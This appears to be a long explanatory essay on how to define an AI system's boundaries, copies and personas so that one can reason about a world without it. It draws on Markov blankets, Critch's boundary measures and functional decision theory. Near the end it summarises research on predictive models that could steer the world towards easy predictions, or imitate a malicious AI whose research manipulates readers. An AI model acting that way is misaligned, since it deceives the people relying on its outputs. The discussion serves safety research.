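One of their examples is a population of birds that hide food and remember where. Scrambling puts each bird in a random environment. The birds, their memories and the forests still exist, but the memories are now about the wrong places, so more birds die within a year. Rocks swapped between fields last about as long as before. Swapped hurricanes also last about as long over the next hour, if their new surroundings have warm water below and cool air above. The birds therefore depend on information in a way that rocks and hurricanes do not.

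The loss is

ΔV = S(scrambled) − S(actual),

where S is the entropy of the system's state at the end, a measure of how widely its possible states are spread. Living things keep themselves within a tiny range of states, so death raises their entropy. The loss can be negative, as with a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

Kolchinsky and Wolpert also scramble only part of the information, to find out which part matters. In a simulation, an agent starts in the middle of five places in a row and knows which one contains food. This is log₂ 5, or about 2.32, bits of information. But the agent can eat food up to one place away, so it doesn't need to distinguish between the three middle places. Removing that distinction does no harm, so the agent needs only the remaining 1.37 bits.

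Scrambling leaves the system in place, so it creates no void, but it in effect replaces each bird's memory with that of another bird from the same population. If all the birds hid their food in exactly the same place in identical forests, any bird's memory would serve any other bird equally well. Scrambling would then do no harm, even though a bird with no memory would starve. Lewis's problem with near-copies therefore arises here too.

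The measure also concerns the system's own survival, not its effect on the world. If the owner charges and repairs the tidying robot regardless of how well it tidies, its knowledge of where the socks are doesn't help it survive and so scores zero. The measure also defines survival loosely, as keeping entropy low. Kolchinsky and Wolpert point out that humans and rhinoceroses both have low entropy, so a system could keep its entropy low without remaining the same kind of thing.

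Someone must first decide where the system ends and its environment begins, how long to wait and which starting probabilities to use. The wait matters because a bird separated from its stores would probably survive the first hour. Kolchinsky and Wolpert suggest, as future work, choosing the division, period and starting probabilities that give the highest score, which might even detect agents automatically. This would make the choice less arbitrary, but a single bird and a whole flock might both score highly, and anyone removing "the agent" would still have to pick one.

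### Agency relative to a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that no definition can avoid such choices. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition requires a prior commitment from the observer, and that the four commitments make up a reference frame.

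The boundary is the easiest to dispute. If a person feels their way with a stick, the agent may or may not include the stick. In a learning program that uses a neural network, the agent could be the entire network and its random-number generator, or only the last few layers. A Markov blanket, a set of variables that statistically separates the inside of a system from the outside, could define the boundary, but Abel and colleagues treat this as one option among several.

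Deciding whether the system is the source of its actions requires a choice of causal variables, an argument that relies on Kenton and colleagues. Some principle is also needed to separate real goals from trivial ones, because a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees can be described as having that temperature as its goal, and a rock can be described as having the goal of rolling downhill. Whether a system adapts depends on what counts as a change. A program that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive in one sense, but in another sense it is a fixed rule.

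*A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this makes agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than of the system, and therefore not an objective feature. The objection goes too far, because speed is also relative to a frame, yet two people who agree on the frame can measure it and get the same answer. But physics has rules for converting speeds between frames, while Abel and colleagues have neither such rules nor a formal definition of a frame. They acknowledge that their argument is purely philosophical so far, and that nobody yet knows which principles for choosing a frame are defensible.

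The 2026 paper instead proposes ranking systems by how they process information and reserving agency for the highest of three classes. This may help to distinguish a person from a thermostat, but it still requires a boundary between the system and its environment. The proposal describes a sensory mechanism that links the environment to the system's internal states, and identifying that mechanism requires first deciding what is internal.

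Other researchers have encountered the same gap. *When is an action caused from within?* (2019) traces the actions of small simulated creatures to causes inside them. The researchers chose beforehand which elements made up each creature, and they concede that a deeper account of agency would need a way to find those elements. *Agency in Physics* (2020) goes further and treats agency as a feature of the description. A physicist may say that an agent compresses a gas with a piston, but the gas would behave the same way if the wind pushed the piston. The "agent" is whatever system has physical connections that the description leaves out. An intervention in a causal model likewise leaves out a variable's usual causes.

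### Absent, disturbed or merely changed

Of the definitions above, only optimisation power needs a world in which the agent is absent or inactive. The others keep the agent and change something, but anyone applying one must first make choices specific to that definition.

| Definition | What differs in the supposed world | What someone must choose first |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation power | The optimiser is absent or does nothing | The ranking of outcomes, and who or what acts in the optimiser's place |
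| Flint's optimising systems | Something disturbs the system | The limits of the system, its target and the disturbances |
| Adaptation, from Kenton and colleagues | The agent's actions have different effects, or none | The variables, and whether the agent includes the process that created it |
| Scrambling, from Kolchinsky and Wolpert | The system's state no longer matches its surroundings | The system's boundary, the period, the starting probabilities and what counts as survival |

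If someone reverses the robot's controls and the robot learns to compensate, that is good evidence that it is an agent, but we still don't know how tidy the room would be without it. The rock in the pipe fails the same test, even though it holds back the water. So a definition that only requires changing the agent can help to decide whether an AI system is an agent, but a claim about how much the system has accomplished still needs a baseline without it.

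## Can a Markov blanket mark what is to be removed?

Removing an agent from a supposed world requires a boundary between the agent and everything else, and most definitions of agency leave someone to choose it. A Markov blanket offers a way to test such a boundary using statistics. It is a set of variables that, once known, makes the inside of a system statistically independent of the outside. If I stands for the inside, O for the outside and B for the blanket, the requirement is

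p(I, O | B) = p(I | B) p(O | B),

or equivalently p(I | B, O) = p(I | B). Someone who knows the blanket learns nothing more about the inside by looking outside.

Suppose that five variables describe an invented chatbot:

- the user's problem;
- the prompt that the user types;
- the model's computation;
- the message on the screen;
- whether the network is overloaded.

The user's problem affects the prompt, which affects the computation, which affects the message. The network also affects the message, because an overloaded network replaces every answer with an apology. In a graph like this, a variable's Markov blanket consists of its direct causes (parents), its direct effects (children) and any other direct causes of those effects (co-parents). The blanket of the computation is therefore the prompt, the message and the state of the network. Only the problem is outside the blanket, and it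 adds no information about the computation once the prompt is known.

The network belongs to the blanket because someone who has seen the prompt and the message can still learn about the computation by checking the network. Suppose the model refuses this prompt 20% of the time, using the same apology. If the apology appears while the network is working normally, the model must have refused. If it appears while the network is overloaded, the chance that the model refused is still only 20%.

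### Friston's sensory and active states

The neuroscientist Karl Friston uses Markov blankets to describe how living things remain distinct from their surroundings. *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a cell membrane, which everything passing between the inside and outside of the cell must cross. The paper's smallest numerical example has one variable each for the inside, the blanket and the outside. The inside and outside variables have a correlation of 1/3, which disappears once the value of the blanket variable is known.

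Friston divides the blanket into sensory states, which carry influence inwards, and active states, which carry it outwards. The chatbot's prompt is a sensory state and its message is an active one. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues describe a 2013 simulation in which Friston applied this scheme to a "primordial soup" of particles that affect one another only at short range. Friston took the eight most densely connected particles as the inside and used their parents, children and co-parents as the blanket. As expected when only neighbours interact, the blanket particles surrounded the inside much as a membrane surrounds a cell.

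A blanket defined at a single moment can fail when the inside and the outside both remember something the blanket no longer contains. Suppose a user types a randomly chosen word, the chatbot reads it, and the user then clears the screen. The user and the chatbot still have the word, but the prompt and the message no longer contain it. The inside and the outside are therefore not independent given the blanket's current state, even though the word reached the chatbot only through the blanket. *Dynamic Markov Blanket Detection for Macroscopic Physics Discovery* (Beck and Ramstead, 2025) avoids this problem by applying the independence requirement to whole histories, since the blanket's history includes the moment when the word was on the screen.

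### Critch's directed boundary

The AI safety researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, deals with memory differently, by measuring only the information that crosses the boundary at each step. Critch divides the world at time t into four parts:

- **E, the environment:** everything outside the system.
- **P, the passive boundary:** features that the environment mainly controls, such as perceptions.
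- **A, the active boundary:** features that the interior mainly controls, such as actions.
- **V, the interior:** everything behind the boundary, which Critch calls the viscera.

If the boundary is perfect, the next states of V and A depend only on the present V, A and P, while the next states of E and P depend only on the present E, A and P. Real boundaries leak, so Critch defines a measure for each direction:

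Infiltration = Agg I((Vₜ₊₁, Aₜ₊₁); Eₜ | Vₜ, Aₜ, Pₜ)

Exfiltration = Agg I((Pₜ₊₁, Eₜ₊₁); Vₜ | Aₜ, Pₜ, Eₜ)

I(X; Y | Z) is the conditional mutual information, the number of bits that Y provides about X to someone who already knows Z. Agg combines the results across time steps, for example by taking their average or maximum. Infiltration is how much the environment helps predict what the system will do next, once the system's own state and inputs are known. Exfiltration is how much the interior helps predict what happens outside next, once the boundary and the environment are known.

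Suppose the environment contains the result of a fair coin toss, which nobody could predict from V, A and P. If a perfect copy of the result appears in the interior at the next step, infiltration for that step is 1 bit. If the copy is wrong 10% of the time, infiltration is

1 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1 + 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.53 bits.

If the result appears in the passive boundary first and the interior reads it from there one step later, infiltration is zero at both steps.

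The choice of Agg can greatly change the result. If the 1-bit leak occurs once in a thousand steps and nothing else leaks, the average is 0.001 bits and the maximum is 1 bit. The probabilities matter too, because infiltration measures information rather than control. If the coin always lands heads, a copy of the result provides no information, so infiltration is zero even if the environment writes "heads" directly into the interior every time. Whoever measures infiltration therefore has to decide which possible histories of the world to consider and how likely each one is.

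The length of the time steps can change the result, though Critch didn't think it was crucial here. Suppose a user types the result of the coin toss and a chatbot reads it half a second later. With steps of a millisecond, the result appears in P before it reaches V, so there is no infiltration. With steps of a minute, the typing and reading can fall within a single step. V then contains information from the environment that was not in P at the start of the step, so the same harmless event counts as 1 bit of infiltration.

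The division into active and passive parts is also debatable. Scott Garrabrant, another researcher, objected that both sides might control some parts of a boundary, or neither might. For example, a user and a chatbot might both control a document they edit together. Critch suggested calculating how much each side controls each feature with the Shapley value, an averaging method that can also divide credit among a team's members. Garrabrant thought this was interesting but too approximate.

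### A boundary around a running copy

Critch developed the definition with living systems in mind, so applying it to a language model is an inference. For one running copy of a model, the interior contains the loaded weights and the intermediate calculations, the passive boundary contains the text waiting to be read, and the active boundary contains the text the model is producing. Everything else is the environment.

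This boundary holds fairly well while the copy answers questions, because the user's words come in through P and the replies go out through A. The random number generator that helps to choose each word has to be placed in either the environment or the interior. If it is in the environment and picks between two equally likely words, 1 bit infiltrates, but nothing does if it is in the interior.

Deleting the interior of this boundary has the following consequences for the candidates:

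| Candidate for removal | Position | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|
| The running copy, with its loaded weights | Inside | It disappears |
| The stored file of weights | Outside | It remains, so the company can start another copy |
| Other running copies | Outside | They keep running |
| Past outputs | Outside, once they have left the active boundary | They remain |
| Influence on developers and users | Outside, in the people themselves | It remains |

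Anna removes the endoscopy software this way. No boundary drawn today could produce Piotr's world, where the doctors remain but the software has never affected their skills. Deleting the interior of a boundary large enough to include the doctors would delete them too. A blanket therefore needs a date, as Lewis's miracle does. To get Piotr's world, one would have to draw the boundary around the software when it arrived in 2021, delete the interior then and work out how the doctors would have developed.

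Critch's measures take the system's present state as known, and the stored file also shows why this helps. The file and the loaded weights contain the same numbers, so anyone who is unsure what the weights are can learn about the inside of the running copy by reading a disk outside it. Knowing the prompt and the reply doesn't remove this dependence, so the copy has no exact Markov blanket at that moment. Infiltration is still zero, because someone who already knows the loaded weights learns nothing new from the file.

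Critch's measures can't determine how much to enclose. A boundary around the company, including its staff and servers, might leak just as little as one around a single copy. The parts of the world don't have to be physically separate, so one could also draw a boundary around every system that runs the same algorithm.

### How training crosses the boundary

The weights usually stay the same while a model is answering questions. During training, a separate program changes them without sending the model any messages. Suppose a person rates a reply as good or bad, with each rating equally likely given the conversation, and the program adjusts the weights to match. The rating never appears in the text that the model reads. If the rating can be determined from the new weights, 1 bit has infiltrated, so the boundary that worked for a deployed copy fails during training. If the program receives the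 wrong rating 10% of the time, the figure is 0.53 bits.

Training a model to predict text is a less clear case. Suppose the passive boundary contains a whole passage, including the word the model must predict. The passage, the old weights and the training rule determine the new weights, so the environment provides no further information. Infiltration is therefore zero, even though the training program still writes directly to the weights. In practice, each update usually combines results from many passages on many machines, so infiltration through a boundary around one machine would not be zero.

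One solution is to count the ratings as inputs. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a general condition under which this works. The paper represents an agent as a program that runs inside a larger computation and can change its own parameters as it learns. It proves that the program is equivalent to an agent interacting with a separate environment if the program's input space coincides with the boundary of its internal state, meaning everything outside that state that determines how the state changes over a chosen number of steps. An agent that learns can therefore have a boundary, provided that the list of inputs is complete.

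The list can grow with the number of steps. Lewandowski and colleagues use Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which the next colour of each cell depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Predicting a cell's colour two steps ahead requires the colours of the 24 cells around it. A boundary that is complete for one step may therefore be too small for two.

Enlarging the boundary to include the training program also changes what is removed. If the program is outside, it remains after the model is deleted and could train a replacement, whereas a program inside is deleted with the model. The larger boundary fits the view of Kenton and colleagues that, for many trained systems, the agent includes the process that created it.

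### What the active boundary does afterwards

Deleting the interior doesn't determine what happens to the active boundary, whose next state normally depends on V, A and P. Suppose a model controls a hospital drug pump and last commanded it to deliver 5 ml an hour. If the model disappears, the command could stay at 5 ml, drop to zero, vary randomly or be whatever a nurse types in. All of these are compatible with the same blanket. Excision therefore still leaves a void, but now only in the system's outputs.

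That is an advantage because, if exfiltration is zero, the interior can affect the rest of the world only through the active boundary. Someone who specifies the pump's future commands doesn't have to specify anything else about the missing model. The silence, gibberish and stand-in chatbot that Armstrong and Levinstein considered are all ways of specifying the output that replaces the missing model's.

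A Markov blanket also makes the problem of near-copies easy to state. Beck and Ramstead point out that if two objects' boundaries have the same history, the objects have the same effect on their environment, whatever is inside them. If a near-copy of the model would send the pump the same commands, replacing the model with it makes no difference to the patient. We can't determine from the blanket whether the near-copy is the right replacement to imagine.

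### A real border or a modelling tool

Bruineberg and colleagues argue that researchers have confused two kinds of Markov blanket. They call the first a Pearl blanket, after the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who introduced the idea. It is a feature of a statistical model that identifies which variables a scientist can ignore when estimating another variable. The second, a Friston blanket, is supposed to be a real border between an agent and the world. The mathematics establishes only the first kind, so belief in the second requires additional assumptions.

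They illustrate this with a network of 20 variables. The blanket depends on which variable is the inside, so someone must choose the inside before looking for its blanket. Friston's soup simulation also depended on choices. It included both Newtonian and electrochemical forces, but Friston used only the electrochemical ones to decide which particles were connected, and he did not justify this.

Even when the variables seem reasonable, co-parents can put things outside a system into its blanket. When a doctor taps a patient's knee with a hammer, neurons in the spinal cord make the leg jerk. The patient's brain can also send a command to those neurons. If the brain's command is the inside and the activity of the spinal neurons is its effect, the hammer is a co-parent, so it is part of the patient's blanket. Counting the spinal neurons as internal doesn't solve the problem, because someone could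 move the leg by kicking it, and that kick would then be part of the blanket.

In the chatbot example, the overloaded network is likewise part of the computation's blanket, although nobody would call it part of the chatbot. Critch's version can put the network in the environment, but the network then changes the message on the screen without going through the passive boundary, which counts as infiltration. One could avoid this by ending the active boundary at the text leaving the company's server and treating the screen as part of the environment. This seems sensible, but it is a decision about the chatbot that the statistics don't require.

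Defenders of blankets can reply that a theory of agents shouldn't be expected to supply a single boundary, and that extra assumptions need not be arbitrary. The philosopher Andy Clark, in *How to Knit Your Own Markov Blanket* (2017), accepts that a system can have several boundaries at once and that they can change. He still takes a blanket as a sign that some real boundary produces the independence.

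That may often be true, but which boundary we find depends on the variables and the data. Bruineberg and colleagues note that brain scans measure activity in small volumes of tissue, so nobody can use them to model the firing of individual neurons. Similarly, if a model of society has only one variable for an AI company, no blanket in it can separate the company's chatbot from its developers.

The criticism is strongest against the claim that the boundary of an AI system has been discovered mathematically. It matters less for a counterfactual, which needs only a clearly drawn line. Once someone has drawn it, a Pearl blanket or Critch's measures can show whether the line misses a way the system can affect the world. If exfiltration is high, for instance because engineers read the model's internal calculations directly, specifying its replies won't be enough to describe a world without it.

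### Systems that move

A more technical objection is that a Markov blanket can't reliably mark the boundary of something that might move in different ways. In *Agent Boundaries Aren't Markov Blankets* (2023), Abram Demski presented an argument by Sam Eisenstat about a grasshopper that might jump left or right. If the variables in a model are the physical properties of small regions of space at particular times, a Markov blanket is a fixed list of these regions. A list that surrounds the grasshopper if it jumps left will surround empty air if it jumps right, and a list that covers both possibilities will enclose a lot of air either way.

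A Markov blanket depends on the probabilities in the model before anyone learns the variables' values, so waiting to see which way the grasshopper jumps doesn't help. If someone already knew every value, no variable would give further information about another, so any list of variables would count as a blanket. Giving the grasshopper its own variable would require the model's creator to identify it first, which is what the blanket was supposed to do.

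The same problem could arise for a chatbot whose provider moves conversations between servers as demand changes. A blanket around the memory of server 12 would no longer contain a conversation that had moved to server 31.

John Wentworth replied in the comments on *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* (2023), an explanation of Critch's proposal. He accepted that the argument holds for blankets made only from the variables in the original causal graph. But the general definition requires only statistical independence, so one can define new variables, such as the temperature of the grasshopper's skin, wherever the skin is. For the chatbot, a suitable variable would be the memory of whichever server is handling the conversation. Wentworth acknowledged that such moving references are tricky and that he had no complete solution.

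Demski withdrew the general claim and added an exception for non-causal blankets to the title. Critch's definition may already allow for this. It calculates the boundary from the state of the whole world, so the boundary can be in different places in different states. Demski doubted that Critch's approximate boundary should be called a Markov blanket, but that is mainly about terminology.

The discussion left open whether the new variables have useful causal properties. A person could know the temperature of the grasshopper's skin and the light falling on it without knowing where the skin is. This matters for removal because an intervention requires something we can set by hand. One suggestion was to build a simpler causal model on top of the detailed one and require every intervention in the simple model to correspond to one in the detailed model.

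A chatbot may be easier to handle than a grasshopper in this respect. Its provider presumably records which server holds each conversation, so "delete the conversation's memory" describes a specific operation on a specific machine. Nave (2022), in *Boundaries and borders gone! But life goes on*, likewise contrasts machines with living things, and argues that organisms don't have stable Markov blankets because they constantly destroy and rebuild their own boundaries.

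### Detecting boundaries that change

Beck and Ramstead tried to solve both problems with an algorithm that looks for boundaries in data. It is meant to choose among the possible blankets and follow them as they move. Finding blankets is computationally hard even if they never change, because the number of possible blankets grows very quickly with the number of parts. The algorithm therefore looks for the division that gives the simplest good description of how the whole system behaves.

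Their algorithm labels every small part of the system at every moment as environment, boundary or inside of an object. A part's label can change over time, but a part can't go from environment to inside without first being boundary. The algorithm summarises each of the three groups with a few hidden variables. The variables for the environment and the inside can influence each other only through those for the boundary.

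The algorithm begins with an initial guess and then repeatedly updates the labels, the hidden variables and the rules for how they change. Beck and Ramstead ran it at least ten times on each problem and kept the result with the best score, which rewards a close fit to the data and penalises complexity. They tested it on four systems:

- **Newton's cradle:** In this toy, a swinging ball hits a row of hanging balls and the ball at the other end swings out. The algorithm usually labelled the moving balls as the object and the nearly stationary ones as the environment, with balls briefly becoming the boundary during collisions.
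- **A burning fuse:** The algorithm labelled the flame as an object that travelled along the fuse and disappeared when the flame went out. The boundary was at the front and back of the burning zone.
- **The Lorenz attractor:** Here a single point moves chaotically between two regions. The algorithm called it "object" in one region, "environment" in the other and "boundary" in between.
- **A simulated cell:** Particles gathered into a nucleus and a membrane. The researchers allowed for 11 objects, and the algorithm used five: a disordered state, two forms of the membrane and two forms of the nucleus.

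The flame is a strong answer to the objection that blankets can't move, because its material constantly changes. An older method that looks for a fixed blanket found a single object in Newton's cradle, centred on the middle ball, no matter how the balls moved.

But the results are less helpful for deciding what to remove. In its second most common solution for Newton's cradle, the algorithm labelled the stationary balls as the boundary, the moving ball on one side as the object and the moving ball on the other side as the environment. Removing the object would then mean removing only what is moving on one side, whereas under the other solution it would mean removing whatever is moving. For the Lorenz attractor, the object is a phase in the movement of a single point, so it is unclear what removing it would mean. The algorithm also sometimes labelled the burned part of the fuse as the object,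 although this solution scored lower than the one that picked out the flame.

None of the four tests involved an AI system. A test on a chatbot would need data on the servers' memory, the messages and the people who read them, and the simplest description might well group the chatbot with its users or split it into several objects. *Formalizing «Boundaries» with Markov blankets* suggests searching for boundaries by causal discovery instead, and gives the work of Kenton and colleagues as an example. But their procedure also starts from variables that a modeller has chosen.

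Even with a correct boundary, a counterfactual also needs a prediction of what happens once everything inside the boundary is gone. Beck and Ramstead say that their current algorithm divides systems sensibly but can't be relied on for prediction. It treats as noise any behaviour that its linear rules can't describe, and without new data its labels soon become little better than guesses.

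## Must copies and similar systems be removed too?

If only one running copy is supposed absent, the other copies remain and may take over its work. Suppose a company uses 1,000 copies of a model to answer customers' emails, and 800 would be enough to keep up. If one copy stops, customers notice no difference because the other 999 absorb its share, but if all 1,000 stop, nobody gets an answer. Removing one copy at a time would therefore suggest that no copy contributes anything, even though together they answer all the emails.

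The Shapley value averages each copy's contribution over all the orders in which the copies could start. Suppose we count only whether the company keeps up with its emails. In any order, only the 800th copy to start changes the result, and each copy has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the 800th. Each copy therefore gets 1/1000 of the credit, and the shares add up to the whole.

Removing one copy shows whether the company could cancel that copy, and removing all of them shows what it would lose if the developer withdrew the model. The Shapley value is useful for dividing a bill or the blame, but it doesn't show how much spare capacity there is. If the company needed all 1,000 copies, losing any one would cause a backlog, yet each copy's Shapley value would still be 1/1000.

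The Shapley value also depends on what counts as one system. Suppose 900 of the copies run one model and 100 run a rival's, and any single copy could do the whole job. The first model gets 90% of the credit if we count copies, but only half if we count models. Courts face a similar difficulty when they have to establish which AI caused a harm. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *How to Count AIs*, point out that AIs can copy, split and merge, and that even today a "single" agent is often several instances of more than one model.

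### Supposing that an algorithm had answered differently

One way to treat copies together is to suppose a change in the algorithm they all run. This idea comes from functional decision theory, a theory of rational choice that Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) set out in *Functional Decision Theory*. In one of their examples, an agent and her psychological twin, in separate rooms, must each cooperate or defect. They get $1,000,000 each if both cooperate and $1,000 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the other gets nothing.

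An agent using causal decision theory holds its twin's choice fixed, so defecting always earns an extra $1,000. Both twins reason this way and leave with $1,000 each. An agent using functional decision theory treats its choice as the output of a function that both twins are computing. If the output were "cooperate", both would cooperate, so the agent cooperates and gets $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the twins to two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which must give the same answer to 6288 + 1048.

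Suppose 1,000 copies of a trading program read the same news and sell the same share, causing its price to collapse. The price would still have collapsed if one copy had held on to its shares, but not if the algorithm's response to that news had been "hold", because then no copy would have sold. As Levinstein and Soares put it in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, all instantiations of a function "counterfactually co-vary".

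Supposing that the algorithm had responded differently also changes accurate predictions of it, including earlier ones. For example, a regulator might have licensed the trading program after running a copy on the same news a month before the collapse. If the algorithm had responded with "hold", the test copy would have held too. An ordinary intervention on today's copies, however, would not change last month's test.

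Things that are merely correlated with the system's decisions stay as they are. Yudkowsky and Soares describe an imaginary lesion that makes people love smoking and also gives them cancer. Someone with the lesion who decided not to smoke would be just as likely to get cancer, because the lesion doesn't compute or predict that decision.

Functional decision theory is a theory of what to choose, so using it to assess an AI's effects extends it. An agent using the theory considers what would follow if the same decision process had reached a different conclusion, which is closer to imagining an AI that does nothing than one that doesn't exist. That conclusion is also specific to a particular input, so a copy that read different news needn't change its answer. Even with the same prompt, a model that chooses its words partly at random may give two answers. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that randomness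 weakens the link between two copies, but they don't think it removes the link.

### Which processes run the same algorithm?

To imagine an algorithm being different, we must know which processes run it. Critch writes in *«Boundaries», Part 3a* that an agent following functional decision theory draws its boundary around every part of the world that runs the same function. This moves the boundary problem from physical space to the space of possible algorithms, where we still have to decide what counts as an algorithm's inputs, outputs and internal workings.

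The philosopher William MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about whether two systems run the same algorithm. *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (MacAskill, 2019) describes an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that it shows a minus sign exactly when the ordinary one would not. The calculators run different algorithms if the sign means "negative" in both countries, but the same algorithm with different notation if it means "positive" abroad. MacAskill argues that there are just two physical processes, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how we choose to read them.

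The difficulty also arises outside decision theory. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir, in *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy*, agree that it is often indeterminate what function a system computes. One kind of indeterminacy they identify concerns how to group a system's physical states and match them to abstract ones. If the matching is loose enough, almost anything runs almost every algorithm. MacAskill imagines that part of the US economy happens to match an agent's decision process, so that supposing a different decision would also mean supposing a different economy.

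A defender can reply that many people's views already require facts about which computation a system performs. If pain depends on a brain's computation, for example, there has to be a right answer about which computation the brain performs. A good theory of computation should also exclude systems that match only by accident, such as the economy. Researchers have built simplified models where the supposed worlds are well defined, because a program works out its options from what it can prove. But none of this supplies the general theory MacAskill asks for.

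For exact copies of an AI model, the objection seems less serious in practice. They come from the same file, and the same table usually converts their numbers into words, so seeing them as alike doesn't require an exotic interpretation. The objection can still matter in unusual cases. Suppose two banks run copies of one credit model, but the first treats an output of 1 as "lend" and the second treats it as "refuse". If the algorithm had output 0, the first bank would have refused a loan and the second would have made one. Whether the banks run the same algorithm depends on where we say it ends. They do if it ends at the number, but not if it ends at the loan.

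### Fine-tuned, distilled and successor models

Exact copies are easier to decide about than related models. Developers fine-tune models (train them further, often on a narrow task), distil them (train another model to imitate their outputs) and replace them with successors. Whether the resulting models should be removed too depends on whether we are removing everything derived from the original or everything similar to it.

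If systems are removed based on ancestry, which ones go depends on the date from which the original is supposed absent. If the original weights vanished today, every related system would remain. If they had never existed, the fine-tuned model would not exist either, because its training started from them, and the distilled model would have had nothing to imitate. The successor is harder to judge, since the company might have built something similar in another way.

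If likeness decides which systems change along with the original, their origin doesn't matter. A distilled model that reaches the same decision by the same reasoning would change too, and so would a rival's model that arrived at that reasoning independently. A fine-tuned model might not, even if its weights are almost the same as the original's. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) reviews experiments in which fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, pushed models into a broadly "evil" character in unrelated conversations. *The Pando Problem* (Kulveit, 2025) argues that, conversely, one could probably recreate an AI's character fairly well by fine-tuning a different model with enough data.

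A high rate of agreement between two models is a reason to look for shared reasoning, but it doesn't show that they are alike enough to remove together. Two trading programs might agree 95% of the time because both follow the same obvious trend, and functional decision theory would count that as a mere correlation. MacAskill argues, however, that there is no sharp line between such correlations and the dependence the theory needs.

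### Weights, conversation or persona

Philosophers who ask whether a language model has a mind have to decide which thing would have it, and what must be removed for that thing to be absent depends on their answer. Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that we talk to a virtual entity tied to the thread of a conversation, rather than to an abstract model or a piece of hardware. Beckmann and Butlin summarise the reasons for rejecting the model and the hardware. A model doesn't change as a conversation proceeds, and it behaves very differently in different conversations. One conversation may move from a server in New York to one in Texas, and a single chip serves many conversations.

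That leaves the "virtual instance", which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines it uses. If the provider switches models halfway through, there are two virtual instances, and Chalmers's thread joins them. Beckmann and Butlin prefer to keep them separate, and add two views based on personas, the fairly stable characters that a model can adopt.

| What the AI is | What its absence removes | What carries on |
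|---|---|---|
| The model | Every copy of the weights | Other models, including fine-tuned versions |
| A physical instance | One machine's share of many conversations | The same conversations on other machines |
| A virtual instance | One model's part in one conversation | Any part that another model plays |
| A thread | The AI's side of one conversation, whichever models produced it | All other conversations |
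| A persona in one conversation | The stretch in which that persona is active | The rest of the conversation |
| A persona across a model | That persona in every conversation with the model | The model's other personas |
| A character on any weights | The character in every model that has it | The same models with other characters |

The last row comes from Kulveit, who also considers a whole family of models and all similar AIs together. Kulveit compares AIs with Pando, an aspen grove in Utah with about 47,000 genetically identical trunks and one root system. Each trunk is an individual in one sense, because felling it leaves the others standing, but the whole grove is also an individual in another sense.

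The philosopher Jonathan Birch rejects the idea of a lasting conversation partner. According to Beckmann and Butlin, he argues that only the transcript and the shared weights link one step of a model's computation to the next, and that this is too little to make the steps one mind. Beckmann and Butlin reply that a model also keeps intermediate results from earlier words and uses them later. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the prediction made at the 101st word or word fragment uses 64,000 such links to the previous 100.

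Beckmann and Butlin tested whether the results a model stores for earlier words sustain a persona. They used a conversation in which Qwen 3 32B had drifted into a persona that claimed to be conscious. They left the text unchanged but shifted the stored results for the model's own earlier words by about 15% along the direction that distinguishes the usual assistant from other characters. Asked "who are you?" ten times, the model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time without the edit and a "language model" every time with it. On 12 further questions, the edit lowered an AI judge's average score from 5.5 to 2.1, on a scale from 0 (fully the assistant) to 9 (fully the other persona).

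This experiment is small and preliminary, but it shows that a persona can be largely removed while the weights, the hardware and the words of the conversation remain. The assistant persona replaced it, so the experiment compares two personas rather than one persona with none.

The persona views disagree about whether deleting a conversation is enough. Suppose a user becomes attached to the "conscious" persona, loses the account and coaxes the same model back into that persona in a new conversation. The user has found the same AI again if an AI is a persona across a model, but a different one if an AI is a thread. Treating an AI as a persona across a model requires personas to have natural boundaries, so that one can tell when the same persona has returned. The evidence that personas occupy a compact, structured space comes from one study of 275 roles in three open models, and the evidence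 for distinct regions within that space is still partial. If personas shade into one another, someone has to choose the point at which one counts as absent.

### A world without any powerful AI

Removing one AI, with all its copies and personas, leaves the AIs that other people built. In *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues argue that these must be removed too if the goal is to use a predictive model to obtain research that people would have produced in other circumstances. The model they consider predicts what would appear in some stream of data, such as the internet.

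A prediction that people act on can make itself come true. If the model predicts that a share price will fall and its users sell, the price falls. A model that took this into account might favour predictions that steer the world towards something easy to predict. One remedy is to ask the model about a world in which nobody reads its prediction. People could commit to ignoring the model whenever a random number generator produces a certain number, and then ask it what would happen if that number came up.

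Hubinger and colleagues think this isn't enough, because other predictors may remain in the supposed world. One of them might forecast what the first model would have output and act on it. Models trained in similar ways may also make similar predictions, so the first model could treat another's output as a stand-in for its own, much as each twin prisoner does with the other's choice. They conclude that the supposed world should probably contain no powerful AI.

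A separate reason for wanting fewer AIs in the imagined world is that a model asked for exceptionally good research may infer that an AI wrote it, and imitate that AI. In 1990, an exceptionally strong game of chess would have been evidence of exceptional human players, but by 2022 it was almost certainly played by a machine. As AI improves, it becomes harder to request outstanding work and have the model predict a human author. If the imagined author is a malicious AI, the research could be designed to manipulate its readers.

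The drawback of removing all powerful AI is that the imagined world differs greatly from the actual one. Hubinger and colleagues suggest supposing that a disaster has destroyed the chip factories, that a solar flare has struck, or even that a nuclear war has set civilisation back but spared enough safety researchers to carry on. A nuclear war would remove much besides AI, so the surviving researchers would be working in very different conditions.

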